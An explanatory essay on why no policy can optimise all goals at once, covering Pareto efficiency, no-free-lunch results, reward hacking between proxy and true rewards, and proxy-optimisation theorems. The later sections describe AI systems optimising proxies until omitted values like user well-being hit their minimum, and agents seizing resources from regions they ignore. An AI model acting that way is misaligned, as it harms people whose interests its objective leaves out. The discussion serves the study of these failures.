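# Why no sequence of actions can optimise every goal at once

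## The claim and its proof

An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. If an agent's choices make any difference to what happens, no sequence of actions is best for every possible goal, and neither is any more elaborate way of acting. Most agents have several goals, and for some collections of goals a single plan can serve each goal as well as a plan devoted to that goal alone.

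The proof takes a few lines, but it raises harder questions about how often agents' actual goals conflict, how an agent should act when they do, and whether an agent must contain something that directs it towards some outcomes rather than others. The answers depend on stating the claim carefully, because different goals can share a best plan.

### Outcomes, policies and goals

Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between two projects, A and B, and each project goes better the more of those hours it gets. The outcome is the number of hours spent on each project, such as seven on A and three on B. In general, an outcome includes everything about how things turn out that matters to at least one of the goals under discussion, and nothing else.

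Wellman and Doyle (1991) impose much the same requirement in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, which set out to ground the goals of AI planning programs in decision theory. The set of outcomes must distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. They allow an outcome to be either the final state of the world or the whole history of states leading to it. If somebody cares about the order of the hours, that order is part of the outcome, so the argument also applies to goals about how something is done.

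A policy is a complete rule for acting, which may depend on what has happened so far and may use chance. The simplest kind is a fixed sequence of actions, such as four hours on A followed by six on B. With a choice between two projects in each of ten hours, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sequences. "Work on A until stuck, then switch" and "toss a coin every hour" are also policies, though not fixed sequences. For theoretical purposes, one can treat the whole policy as a single choice made at the start. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes this approach, in which each "action" stands for an entire sequence, and notes two drawbacks. The list of options grows exponentially, and it loses the structure that lets a human planner reject at once every plan that begins with a foolish step. These are serious problems for anyone who has to compute a decision, but they do not affect a claim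 about which policies exist.

A goal is a ranking or scoring of outcomes. When numbers are needed, the goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For project A the number can be the hours spent on A, and for project B the hours spent on B. If a policy uses chance, its score is the expected number, which is the average of the possible outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Tossing a coin to decide which project gets all ten hours therefore scores 5 on each goal. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* distinguishes ordinal preferences, where only the order counts, from cardinal preferences, where the size of the differences also counts. An order is enough when the result of every policy is certain, but not when chance is involved. For example, someone who prefers ten hours to five and five to none might prefer either a sure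 five hours or an even chance of ten or none.

A policy that is best for every goal in a given set is a shared optimum of that set. The two projects have no shared optimum, because the only policy that is best for A gives A all ten hours, and the only policy that is best for B gives B the same ten hours. They do have many Pareto-efficient policies. A policy is Pareto-efficient when no available policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Giving six hours to A and three to B is not Pareto-efficient, since the idle hour could go to either project without taking time from the other. Any division that uses all ten hours is Pareto-efficient. Pareto efficiency therefore rules out wasted hours, but it doesn't rule out ten-nil, five-five or nil-ten.

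In everyday speech and much of AI planning, "goal" has a narrower meaning: a condition that the agent tries to bring about, such as Sam having coffee or the wall being up. Such a goal fits the definition above as a utility function with only two values, one for outcomes that meet the condition and one for those that don't. Wellman and Doyle objected that two values are too few. In their example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. This goal gives the monkey no reason to choose between two plans that both yield bananas, and no guidance when no plan does. But the bananas might come late, or be few and bad, or the monkey might slip on a peel while fetching them, and some of these outcomes are worse than having no bananas.

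So Wellman and Doyle define goals by way of preferences. A condition counts as a goal if the agent finds each outcome in which it holds at least as good as the matching outcome in which it fails, with everything else the same. Staying out of the rain passes this test. Wearing a raincoat does not, because the agent prefers the coat in the rain and prefers to be without it otherwise. (The verdict on the raincoat can change if one carves up the outcomes differently, as they show at some length.)

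Wellman and Doyle then used the definition in reverse to ask how much of an agent's preferences can be recovered from a list of its goals alone, and found that rather little can. One outcome ranks at least as high as another only if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two are alike in all the respects that the goals leave out. This is very nearly the comparison behind Pareto efficiency, and it likewise cannot rank an outcome that satisfies only one goal against an outcome that satisfies only a different goal. They conclude that getting a unique choice in all circumstances requires adding something to the list, such as the relative strength of the agent's preference for each of the competing goals.

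### The premise and the proof

The claim's only premise is that choices have consequences, meaning that at least two of the available policies lead to different outcomes or to different probabilities of outcomes. This premise is easy to satisfy, because the agent need not know which policy leads to which outcome, and a difference of one in a thousand in the probability of a single outcome is enough.

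Even this fails in some situations. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between the states of an environment and collect a reward for each state they visit. Some of these environments contain a terminal state, which no action leads out of. An agent in a terminal state still formally has policies, but they all lead to the same future, so every policy is optimal for every goal.

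Now take two available policies, P and Q, that do differ in their consequences. Some outcome (or some range of outcomes) is then more probable under P than under Q. Let g be the goal that gives this outcome the number 1 and every other outcome the number 0. The expected score of a policy on g is just the probability that the outcome comes about. Writing g(P) for the score of P on g, we have

g(P) > g(Q).

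Next consider the reverse of g, the goal −g, which has the same numbers with the sign changed. Whatever does better on g does worse on −g. Suppose that some policy S were best for both. Since S is best for g, it scores at least as high on g as P does, so g(S) ≥ g(P). Since S is best for −g, it scores at least as high on −g as Q does, so −g(S) ≥ −g(Q), which is the same as g(S) ≤ g(Q). Together these give

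g(P) ≤ g(S) ≤ g(Q),

and that contradicts the first inequality. No policy is best for both g and −g, and therefore no policy is best for every goal.

A policy that is best for both a goal and its reverse would have to earn the highest and the lowest attainable scores on that goal at once. That is possible only if the two scores are equal, and P and Q show that they are not. In the ten-hour example, if the goal is hours spent on project A, S would have to spend ten hours on A and also none.

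The goal g in this proof looks artificial because it was chosen only to give P and Q different scores, but nearly any other goal would also work. If there are finitely many outcomes, a goal is a list of numbers, one for each outcome. The difference between the scores of P and Q is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of that outcome. P and Q tie only if this sum is exactly zero. The lists for which it is zero form a thin slice through the space of all lists, like a line through a plane, and a list drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on that slice. Turner and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect for their reward functions. Almost every goal therefore gives P and Q different scores, and no policy is best for both such a goal and its reverse.

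The reversal argument seems to have no standard source. It is so short that many people have probably found it independently. The closest published theorems prove something stronger or narrower about particular kinds of decision problem.

### Why the way of choosing does not matter

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chose S. It concerns the available policies, and any procedure an agent follows will produce one of them, whether the agent acts from habit, acts at random or reasons for a week beforehand. Even an agent with perfect foresight, which knows exactly what every hour of work will yield, still has only ten hours.

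Enlarging the set of policies does not help either. An agent with more time, money or skill gains new policies, but the proof still holds as long as the set contains P and Q, or any other two policies with different consequences. Extra resources may well remove the conflict between a particular pair of goals, but they cannot remove the conflict among all goals. For example, if neither project can use more than ten hours, an agent with twenty hours can give both projects all the time they can use.

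A coin toss between two policies can be fair to both sides, but its score on any goal is the average of the two policies' scores. If those scores differ, the average is below the higher one, so the toss does worse on that goal than the better policy.

The remaining policy is to alternate between the goals, which most people would try first. In the ten-hour example, this gives each project five hours, a sensible compromise. But alternating can also be worse than picking one goal. Suppose that A and B are now tasks that need six hours each, and that five hours of work on a task are worth nothing. Alternating hour by hour puts five hours into each and finishes neither. Spending six hours on A finishes A without making the result for B any worse, since alternating would not have finished B either. The even split is therefore not Pareto-efficient.

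| Policy for ten hours, two six-hour tasks | Chance of finishing A | Chance of finishing B |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate hour by hour | 0 | 0 |
| Six hours on A, the rest on B | 1 | 0 |
| Six hours on B, the rest on A | 0 | 1 |
| Toss one coin, then stay with the winning task for six hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a new coin every hour | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The last two rows differ in whether the agent chooses at random once or at every step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent in a hallway that can walk left or right. If the agent picks a direction at random at every step, instead of picking once and sticking to it, it mostly stays around the middle. With the two tasks, an agent that tosses a coin once always finishes one of them, while an agent that tosses at every step finishes neither about a quarter of the time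 (whenever the ten tosses split five and five). An agent trying to be impartial between A and B therefore does better to choose at random once, at the start.

Turner and colleagues make a similar point about long-run alternation. In one corner of a small environment, the agent can settle in either of two neighbouring states or move back and forth between them forever. No reward function makes alternating the uniquely best policy. If one state has a higher reward, staying there is better, and if the rewards are equal, alternating only ties with staying put. This is because the reward attaches to states and not to patterns, so alternating earns no reward of its own, and because the agent can remain in either state. Elsewhere in the same environment, there is a state where the agent cannot stay for two consecutive steps. If that state has a high reward, going back and forth is the best policy.

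### All goals, or a given set of goals

The claim so far concerns all conceivable goals, but an actual agent has only a handful. A simple test, little more than the definition written out, determines whether these can all be optimised at once. Each goal has a set of policies that are best for it. The goals have a shared optimum exactly when at least one policy belongs to every set.

In the example of the two six-hour tasks, the best policies for A are certain to give it at least six hours, while the best for B leave A with at most four, so no policy is best for both. If each task needed only five hours, only policies that split the time evenly would be best for both. Alternating between the tasks, which finishes neither when they take six hours, would then be optimal for each. With four-hour tasks, there would be time to spare. The goals of finishing A and finishing B are the same in all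 three cases, but the circumstances leave different amounts of room for achieving both.

Three or more goals can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible. For example, three friends might have to choose one of three restaurants, where each friend dislikes a different restaurant and rates the other two equally. Any two of the friends can find a restaurant that both rate best, but there is no restaurant that all three rate best.

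Two goals can rank many policies very differently and still share an optimum. Opposite rankings of some pair of policies are much more common than the lack of a shared optimum. Skalse and colleagues discuss a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. One goal gives a point for every clean room, and the other gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both goals, while cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, so the goals rank these two policies in opposite orders. Cleaning the whole house is still best for both. However, if two goals each have a best policy but share no optimum, they must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, because each goal ranks its own best policy above the other goal's.

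Disagreement of the milder kind is close to universal among policies that use chance. Skalse and colleagues call a goal trivial if all policies score the same on it. For decision problems with finitely many states and actions, and goals that add up rewards step by step, they prove that any two non-trivial goals either rank all policies identically or rank some pair of them in opposite orders. Their reasoning is easiest to follow for policies that may depend on the past. Suppose that two goals never rank a pair in opposite orders. Then one policy is best for both and another is worst for both. For each goal, some mixture of these two matches the score of any given policy. If matching a policy's score takes a 30 per cent share of the best policy on one goal and a 50 per cent share on the other, a mixture with a 40 per cent share scores higher than that policy on the first goal and lower on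 the second, which contradicts the assumption. So the shares must always be equal, which means that the two goals rank all policies alike.

Suppose one of the robot's goals counts all three rooms and the other counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply cleans some rooms and leaves others, the two goals never rank a pair of options in opposite orders. But they can if the robot may also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. The toss scores a half on both goals, while cleaning the kitchen scores one on the first goal and nothing on the second, so the goals rank these two options in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, in general, if an agent has only finitely many policies and they do not all lead to the same results, then for any goal there is a non-trivial one that ranks the policies differently but never puts two of them in the opposite order. Once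 chance is allowed, considering only good policies does not remove the conflict, because the theorem still holds for policies within some small margin of the best. A clean house is still best for all the goals in the example.

Whether a given set of goals conflicts is a question of fact, and conflict comes in degrees. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009) argues in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* that, because we set goals in order to achieve them, a rational set of goals ought to be coherent "at least to some degree". That seems the right standard. If rationality required one sequence of actions to be best for every goal, it would be irrational to have two projects that compete for the same free time.

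### Whether the result is trivial

A reader may feel cheated by the proof. Everyone already knows that a wall cannot be both built and not built, and nobody wants both. If the impossibility depends on pairing each goal with its exact reverse, and agents do not have such pairs of goals, it is hard to see how the result is relevant to them.

The objection is correct about the goals of actual agents. The proof does not show that any person, animal or machine has conflicting goals, and no restatement of it could. Showing that an agent's goals conflict requires facts about time, money and circumstance.

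Reverse goals can arise in ordinary situations. If the agent in the ten-hour example uses all its time, the score for project B is ten minus the score for project A. The two scores therefore rank the policies that use all ten hours in exactly opposite orders. This happens because the projects share the same hours, not because anyone designed B to thwart A.

A policy that was best in itself, without reference to any goal, would presumably have to be best for every goal, and the proof shows that no such policy exists. Someone who recommends a plan as simply optimal has therefore already set some goals aside. The reasons for doing so may be excellent, usually that nobody holds those goals, but they are reasons about goals, and better forecasting or faster computation does not supply them. Being optimal for some goal does not distinguish a policy either. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier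 result that, for any behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal, and they adapt the construction to their own simpler class of policies and rewards.

Pareto efficiency also fails to distinguish between policies when it is applied to all goals together. Whenever a policy improves on another for some goal, it does worse for the reverse of that goal, so every policy is Pareto-efficient, even the wasteful ones. A similar result holds for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent learning in an unknown environment. Theorists had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal across a very wide class of environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) made this result much less significant by proving that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that wide. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement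 Learning* (2016) explains how to construct "buddy environments" for any policy, which reward it and punish the others, so that no other policy can match it in every environment. A buddy environment plays the same role as a goal that favours the policy in the reversal argument, although here the environment varies instead of the goal.

The same thing happens with ten hours to divide. If projects A and B are the only goals, leaving an hour idle is inefficient. Adding a third goal, to have as much free time as possible, makes every division of the ten hours efficient, including the one in which no work gets done.

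## How widely goals conflict

The reversal proof pairs a goal with its exact opposite, so it doesn't show how often ordinary goals conflict. That depends on which goals one considers and on what counts as a conflict. All policies do equally well when averaged over an evenly spread collection of goals. Almost any two goals rank some pair of policies differently, though often neither policy is the best for either goal. Goals that draw on the same limited resource can conflict more severely, because pursuing one as far as possible uses up what the others need.

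### Averages over many goals

Suppose there are three possible outcomes and three goals, and each goal gives 1 to a different outcome and 0 to the other two. Whichever outcome occurs, exactly one goal scores 1, so the average score is a third. Choosing actions at random does not change this average. For example, a policy that leads to the three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has expected scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three goals, which also average a third.

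The same holds for any finite number of outcomes if the goals are spread evenly over them. To make "evenly" exact, take a finite collection of goals and suppose that swapping the scores of any two outcomes always turns a goal in the collection into a goal that is also in the collection. For two outcomes x and y, the swap matches each goal with a partner that gives y the score that the first goal gives x. The scores that the whole collection gives x are therefore the same numbers as the scores it gives y, in a different order, and the two outcomes have the same average. Call this average c. If a policy leads to each outcome x with probability p(x), its average expected score over the collection is

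Σ p(x) · c = c,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy gets c, whether it comes from a week of planning or from a pair of dice.

This goes further than the reversal proof, which does not rule out a policy that is better than the rest for most goals. Planning is still useful to an agent that knows which of the three goals it has. It can score 1 on that goal every time, while an agent that picks an outcome at random averages a third. Planning for one goal raises the score on that goal and lowers the combined score on the other two by the same amount.

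Goals also rarely share a best outcome when they are evenly spread. If each goal's best outcome is an independent random draw from ten possible outcomes, two goals have the same best outcome one time in ten, and three goals all have the same one only one time in a hundred.

A better-known result has a similar flavour. David Wolpert and William Macready published it in 1997 in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns an algorithm that searches a finite set X for a point where some unknown function f, with values in a finite set Y, is high (or low). The algorithm examines m different points one at a time, and it may use the values it has already seen to choose the next point. Let d be a list of m values. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

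Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all functions f from X to Y. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found, such as the best value so far, therefore has the same average for both algorithms. The reason is that the values already seen are no guide to the rest. Among all the functions that fit those values, every possible value is equally common at each point not yet examined. Suppose that each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin. Over all eight arrangements, the rule "after finding a coin, open the box next to it" does no better than opening the boxes from left to right.

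The no-free-lunch theorem concerns a searcher that lacks information about f. A searcher that knew f could go straight to the best point, and one that examined every point would find the best one whatever f is. In the argument about averages, even an agent that knows every goal and the result of every policy brings about an outcome that satisfies only one goal in three.

Both results depend on goals being evenly spread, but real goals are not. More people want a house to stay standing than want it to burn down. If nine people want the first of three outcomes, one wants the second and nobody wants the third, the first outcome satisfies nine tenths of them. Restricting the form of goals can be enough to make them uneven. Skalse and colleagues examined a tiny environment with two states and two actions, in which an agent has four policies that do not use chance. These policies can be ranked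 in 24 ways without ties, but reward functions can produce only 12 of those rankings.

The reply is correct, and it removes most of the argument's practical force. But anyone who expects a policy to do well for goals in general is still relying on facts about which goals are common. Some policies, such as earning money, do well for many common goals, but the person who wants the second outcome still doesn't get it.

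### Disagreement between two goals

As the previous section explained, Skalse and colleagues proved that any two non-trivial goals conflict over at least some policies, unless they rank all policies alike. They studied this because designers often have a machine optimise a proxy for what they care about. They call two reward functions unhackable if the functions never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may tie policies that the other does not.

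The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. The reward at each step depends on the current state and action, and later rewards count for less. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Both goals must be non-trivial on the set of policies.

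The mixing argument in the previous section proves the theorem for policies that may depend on the past. It fails for policies that respond only to the current state, because an agent that mixes two of them at the start has to remember which one it drew. For these policies, Skalse and colleagues use a geometric proof:

1. Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These visit counts are the coordinates of a point. The policy's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the rewards are the weights. An open set of policies fills out a whole region of the space of possible visit counts.
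2. Choose a point inside the region. For each reward function, the points with the same score as this one form a flat surface through it (a line, if the space is a plane). If the two functions had different surfaces, these would cross and leave a wedge in which the first score is higher and the second is lower. Some policy in the region lies in that wedge, so the functions would be hackable. The surfaces must therefore coincide.
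3. Because scores are weighted sums, each function's surfaces of equal score are parallel everywhere. The two functions therefore tie exactly the same policies throughout the set. With the same ties and no opposite orders, they have the same ranking.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the slopes of two goals' scores. At any policy, each goal has a direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise its score fastest. If the two directions agree at every policy, the goals rank all policies in the same order. If they differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises one score and lowers the other.

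The same paper corrects the companion result about finitely many policies, which the previous section gave in its original form. According to that result, for any goal there is a non-trivial second goal that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. This is true if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. It is not enough for the policies to differ in their results, because if there are just two policies and the first goal prefers one of them, a non-trivial second goal can only agree with that preference or reverse it.

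Conflict in the theorem's sense is often less serious than it sounds. Suppose that outcomes A, B and C score 10, 5 and 0 on one goal and 10, 0 and 5 on another. The goals rank B and C in opposite orders, so they are hackable, but A is best for both. The goals also rank some near-optimal policies in opposite orders. A policy with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of B scores 9.5 on the first goal and 9 on the second, and replacing B with C reverses these scores. Both policies are still within a point of the maximum on both goals.

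If A becomes unavailable, B is best for the first goal, C is best for the second, and a coin toss between them scores only 2.5 on each. The two goals' scores correlate at 0.5 across all three outcomes, but at −1 across B and C alone. The goals have not changed, so the conflict comes from the available options, as it did with the tasks in the previous section.

Unhackability is too strict a test of whether two goals are compatible in practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the definition "clearly too restrictive" as a test of a reasonable proxy. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, since some disagreements concern behaviour that will never come up. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing goal gives no credit for doing so.

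### Goals that share a resource

An outcome like A, which is best for every goal, is often out of reach because there is not enough time, money or material to serve all the goals fully. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an agent with limited resources optimises only some of the things that matter. In the model, a state of the world consists of L numbers, called attributes, each with a lowest possible value. A person's utility and a cost function both rise with every attribute, and only states whose cost stays within a fixed limit are feasible. The person hands the work to a machine, whose proxy utility covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers. If each attribute counts as a separate goal, the machine pursues some of the goals and ignores the rest.

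Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy's score, so the machine had not yet reached the best state for the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being and some spare capacity.

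| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| All attributes equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Best state for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The proxy's score rises at every stage, while overall utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rises, levels off and then drops, and they find an eventual loss whichever pair of attributes the proxy covers.

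Their second theorem concerns how large the loss can get. It assumes compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either running out of resources or pushing utility below that level. Under this condition, optimising any such proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also show that the theorem fails without the condition. Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. It holds, for example, if utility and cost are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, the marginal cost of each attribute never falls below some positive amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

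The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when optimising a proxy does harm. If utility is x + y, where neither attribute can fall below zero and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the best state has both attributes at about 3.32. Optimising a proxy that covers only x raises x to about 4.25 and leaves y at zero. The set of possible states is compact, but whether utility falls depends on the starting point. It falls from 6 to about 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they both start at 2. The theorem guarantees a loss only when an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and here y can't fall below zero.

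Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve, so utility always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and the proxy still leads to the same lopsided state, but compactness fails. Changing the numbers without changing any comparison between states should not affect whether a policy harms someone.

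Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best state, because it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. In the example with x and y, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from x = y = 3.

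These conditions nearly restate the harm they are meant to explain, but they identify what to check. They also allow for proxies that do no harm. If utility is x + 2y and the limit is x + y ≤ 5, putting everything into y is best for both overall utility and a proxy that covers only y. The omitted attribute x still ends up at its minimum, which is the worst outcome for someone whose only goal is x. Both sets of theorems describe the state that optimisation eventually reaches, so they don't show how soon the harm begins.

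### Taking resources from things one does not care about

An agent can also damage a goal unrelated to its own. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the world into regions. Actions in each region can consume or produce resources, which the agent can use in any region. The agent's utility is the sum of what each region's final state contributes, and the agent is indifferent to a region if all its possible states contribute the same amount.

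Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a region that an agent doesn't care about but that can yield more resources than the agent uses to exploit it. They prove that if those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

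They illustrate this with a world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose its score is the number of 1s outside a region that holds the bits 0110, and the other regions together contain four 0s. The agent's best strategy is to burn all four bits in the region and use the energy to change the four 0s elsewhere into 1s. Anyone who wanted to preserve the pattern 0110 loses it, although the pattern is not part of the agent's goal.

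The model shows that two goals can concern entirely separate things and still conflict, because the same energy could serve either of them. It does not show how often this happens. Its agent always finds the best strategy, and its regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that real decision-makers, who have to rely on approximations, might never find such a strategy.

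### A simulated example

Goals can also conflict through side effects. In *World Dynamics* (1971), the engineer Jay Forrester presented a computer model of how the world's population, natural resources and pollution develop together. *CEDAR* (Tian, 2026) uses language models to search for improved versions of it. At each step, a language model proposes changes, a program runs the altered simulation, and a language model judges the results. Each search tries 100 versions. Tian first had the system pursue one aim at a time: a larger population, slower depletion of resources or slower growth of pollution. Pursuing one aim made the results for the others worse.

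Tian then asked for all three at once, allowing changes only to the model's coefficients, by at most 50 per cent. In the original simulation, 69 per cent of the resources were used up and pollution grew 46-fold. In the best version from one search, the population grew 6.4-fold, only 19.9 per cent of the resources were used up, and pollution improved as well. Progress was uneven, as an earlier version had used up about 22 per cent of the resources and the next two used up 36 and 41 per cent while population growth rose from 3.2-fold to 6.3-fold.

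These numbers come from a language model's summaries of the search, and Tian acknowledges a risk of circularity because the same kind of model proposes and judges the versions. The joint search also succeeded by altering the simulated world, for instance by making capital more productive, which is closer to inventing better technology than to choosing a better policy with existing technology.

Tian describes the original model as already close to Pareto-efficient. But the joint search found changes that improved the results for all three aims, so the original was not efficient for the kinds of change the search allowed. Some of the harm in the single-aim searches therefore came from ignoring the other aims rather than from unavoidable trade-offs. Some trade-offs remained, however. The instructions asked for the best balance without defining it, and a search using Anthropic's Claude favoured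 population while one using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 favoured resources.

### When goals support each other

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that more of any attribute is always better and always uses more resources. These assumptions rule out cases where pursuing one goal helps achieve another. Relaxing either assumption can remove the conflict.

If goals can be completed, an agent with enough resources can satisfy all of them. An agent with twenty hours, for example, can finish two projects that need ten hours each. Likewise, in the world of bits, once every bit outside the neglected region is a 1, burning the bits inside it gains nothing, so leaving 0110 alone is also optimal. Goals that draw on separate resources do not compete unless one resource can be exchanged for the other.

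Progress on one goal can also make another goal faster to achieve. Suppose the agent with ten hours for projects A and B can spend four hours on A to produce a tool that doubles the speed of work on B. Spending all ten hours on B achieves ten hours' worth of progress. Spending four hours on A and then six on B achieves twelve, so the best policy for B includes four hours on A. If A needs only those four hours, this policy is optimal for both goals. If A always benefits from more time, the first four hours serve both goals, but the goals compete for the remaining six.

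Even goals without a shared optimum can often improve together for a while, as the slopes used to prove the unhackability theorem also show. If two goals have different directions of fastest improvement at some policy, some small step helps the first goal and hurts the second. But unless the two directions are exactly opposite, a small step midway between them helps both. This assumes that the agent can move in any direction, which it cannot do once it has used up a shared budget. Improving three goals together is harder. If their directions of fastest improvement lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, any two of the goals can improve together, but no small step improves all three.

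Pursuing only some goals can therefore raise overall utility, under conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out. If the machine can hold the attributes omitted from the proxy constant, every gain for a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in overall utility. If it cannot, the proxy should cover the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resources. A machine that wastes no resources then raises overall utility, as long as it makes only small changes. In the recommendation example, an extra unit of an attribute at level s uses about 2s units of resources, so it yields about 1/(2s) of utility per unit of resources. At the start this is 1/4 for revenue and engagement, and 1/12 for diversity and well-being. Optimising revenue and engagement therefore helps until all four attributes reach 5 and yield 1/10 each. After that, the person has to change the proxy or stop the machine, because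 each further gain in revenue adds less utility than is lost from diversity and well-being.

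## The case for one common scale

An agent whose goals conflict still has to act. Whenever it gives up some of one goal to get more of another, it accepts a rate of exchange between them, knowingly or not. Many economists and decision theorists hold that a rational agent keeps these rates consistent and therefore acts as if it were maximising a single utility function. This function is a common scale that combines the agent's goals and settles every conflict between them.

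Trading one goal against another at inconsistent rates can leave an agent with less of everything it wants. Suppose an agent measures its progress on projects A and B in points. On Monday it gives up three points on A for one point on B, and on Tuesday it gives up three points on B for one point on A. It has now lost two points on each project. No single rate justifies both trades, because Monday's makes sense only if a point on B is worth at least three on A, and Tuesday's only if a point on A is worth at least three on B.

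The agent's rates can vary and still be consistent. A point on B may be worth more when the agent has few points on B, as long as all its rates come from one function of the two scores. An agent that refuses every trade also avoids the loss, so the example doesn't prove that every agent needs a common scale. The theorems that support this view rely on stronger assumptions.

### Weighted sums

The simplest common scale multiplies each goal's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose policy P scores 10 on one goal and 0 on another, policy Q scores 8 and 6, and policy R scores 0 and 10. The weights determine which policy has the highest sum.

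| Weights on the two goals | P (10, 0) | Q (8, 6) | R (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 | 7.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 2 | 6.4 | 8 |

All three policies are Pareto-efficient, and each is best for some weights. The same is true in general if the agent can mix policies by chance, for example by tossing a coin between P and Q. Every Pareto-efficient policy then maximises some weighted sum of the goals in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive. With two goals, the argument runs as follows:

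1. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores. By mixing two policies, the agent can reach any point on the straight line between them. The set of attainable points is therefore convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes.
2. Take the point of an efficient policy. The points that are better for both goals lie above it and to its right, and none of them is attainable.
3. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. Here the line passes through the efficient point, with the attainable points on one side and the better points on the other.
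4. The slope of the line gives the weights. All points on the line have the same weighted sum, and no attainable point has a higher one. If a weight were negative, a large enough gain on that goal would lower the sum, and some of the better points would lie on the wrong side of the line.

For example, a coin toss between P and Q scores (9, 3). Moving along the line from P to Q gains three points on the second goal for each point lost on the first, so the weights are 0.75 for the first goal and 0.25 for the second. P, Q and the coin toss all have a weighted sum of 7.5, while R has only 2.5. With more than two goals, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a hyperplane. Mathematicians call the general result the supporting-hyperplane theorem.

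*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a sharper version for decision problems with finitely many states, actions and steps. The attainable set then has flat sides and finitely many corners, and the efficient policies are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum in which every weight is positive. If some weights are zero, an inefficient policy can also maximise the sum. In one of the paper's examples, one option scores (0.8, 0.2) and another (0.8, 0.7). If all the weight is on the first goal, the two tie, although the second is plainly better.

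Even when suitable weights exist, they may not single out the policy the agent wants. In the ten-hour example, if the weights are equal, all divisions that use every hour tie. With any other weights, the best division gives all ten hours to one project, so no weights make five-five the only best choice. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation instead. This rule multiplies each goal's shortfall from its highest attainable score by a weight, then chooses the policy that makes the largest result as small as possible. With equal weights, it selects five-five.

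### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

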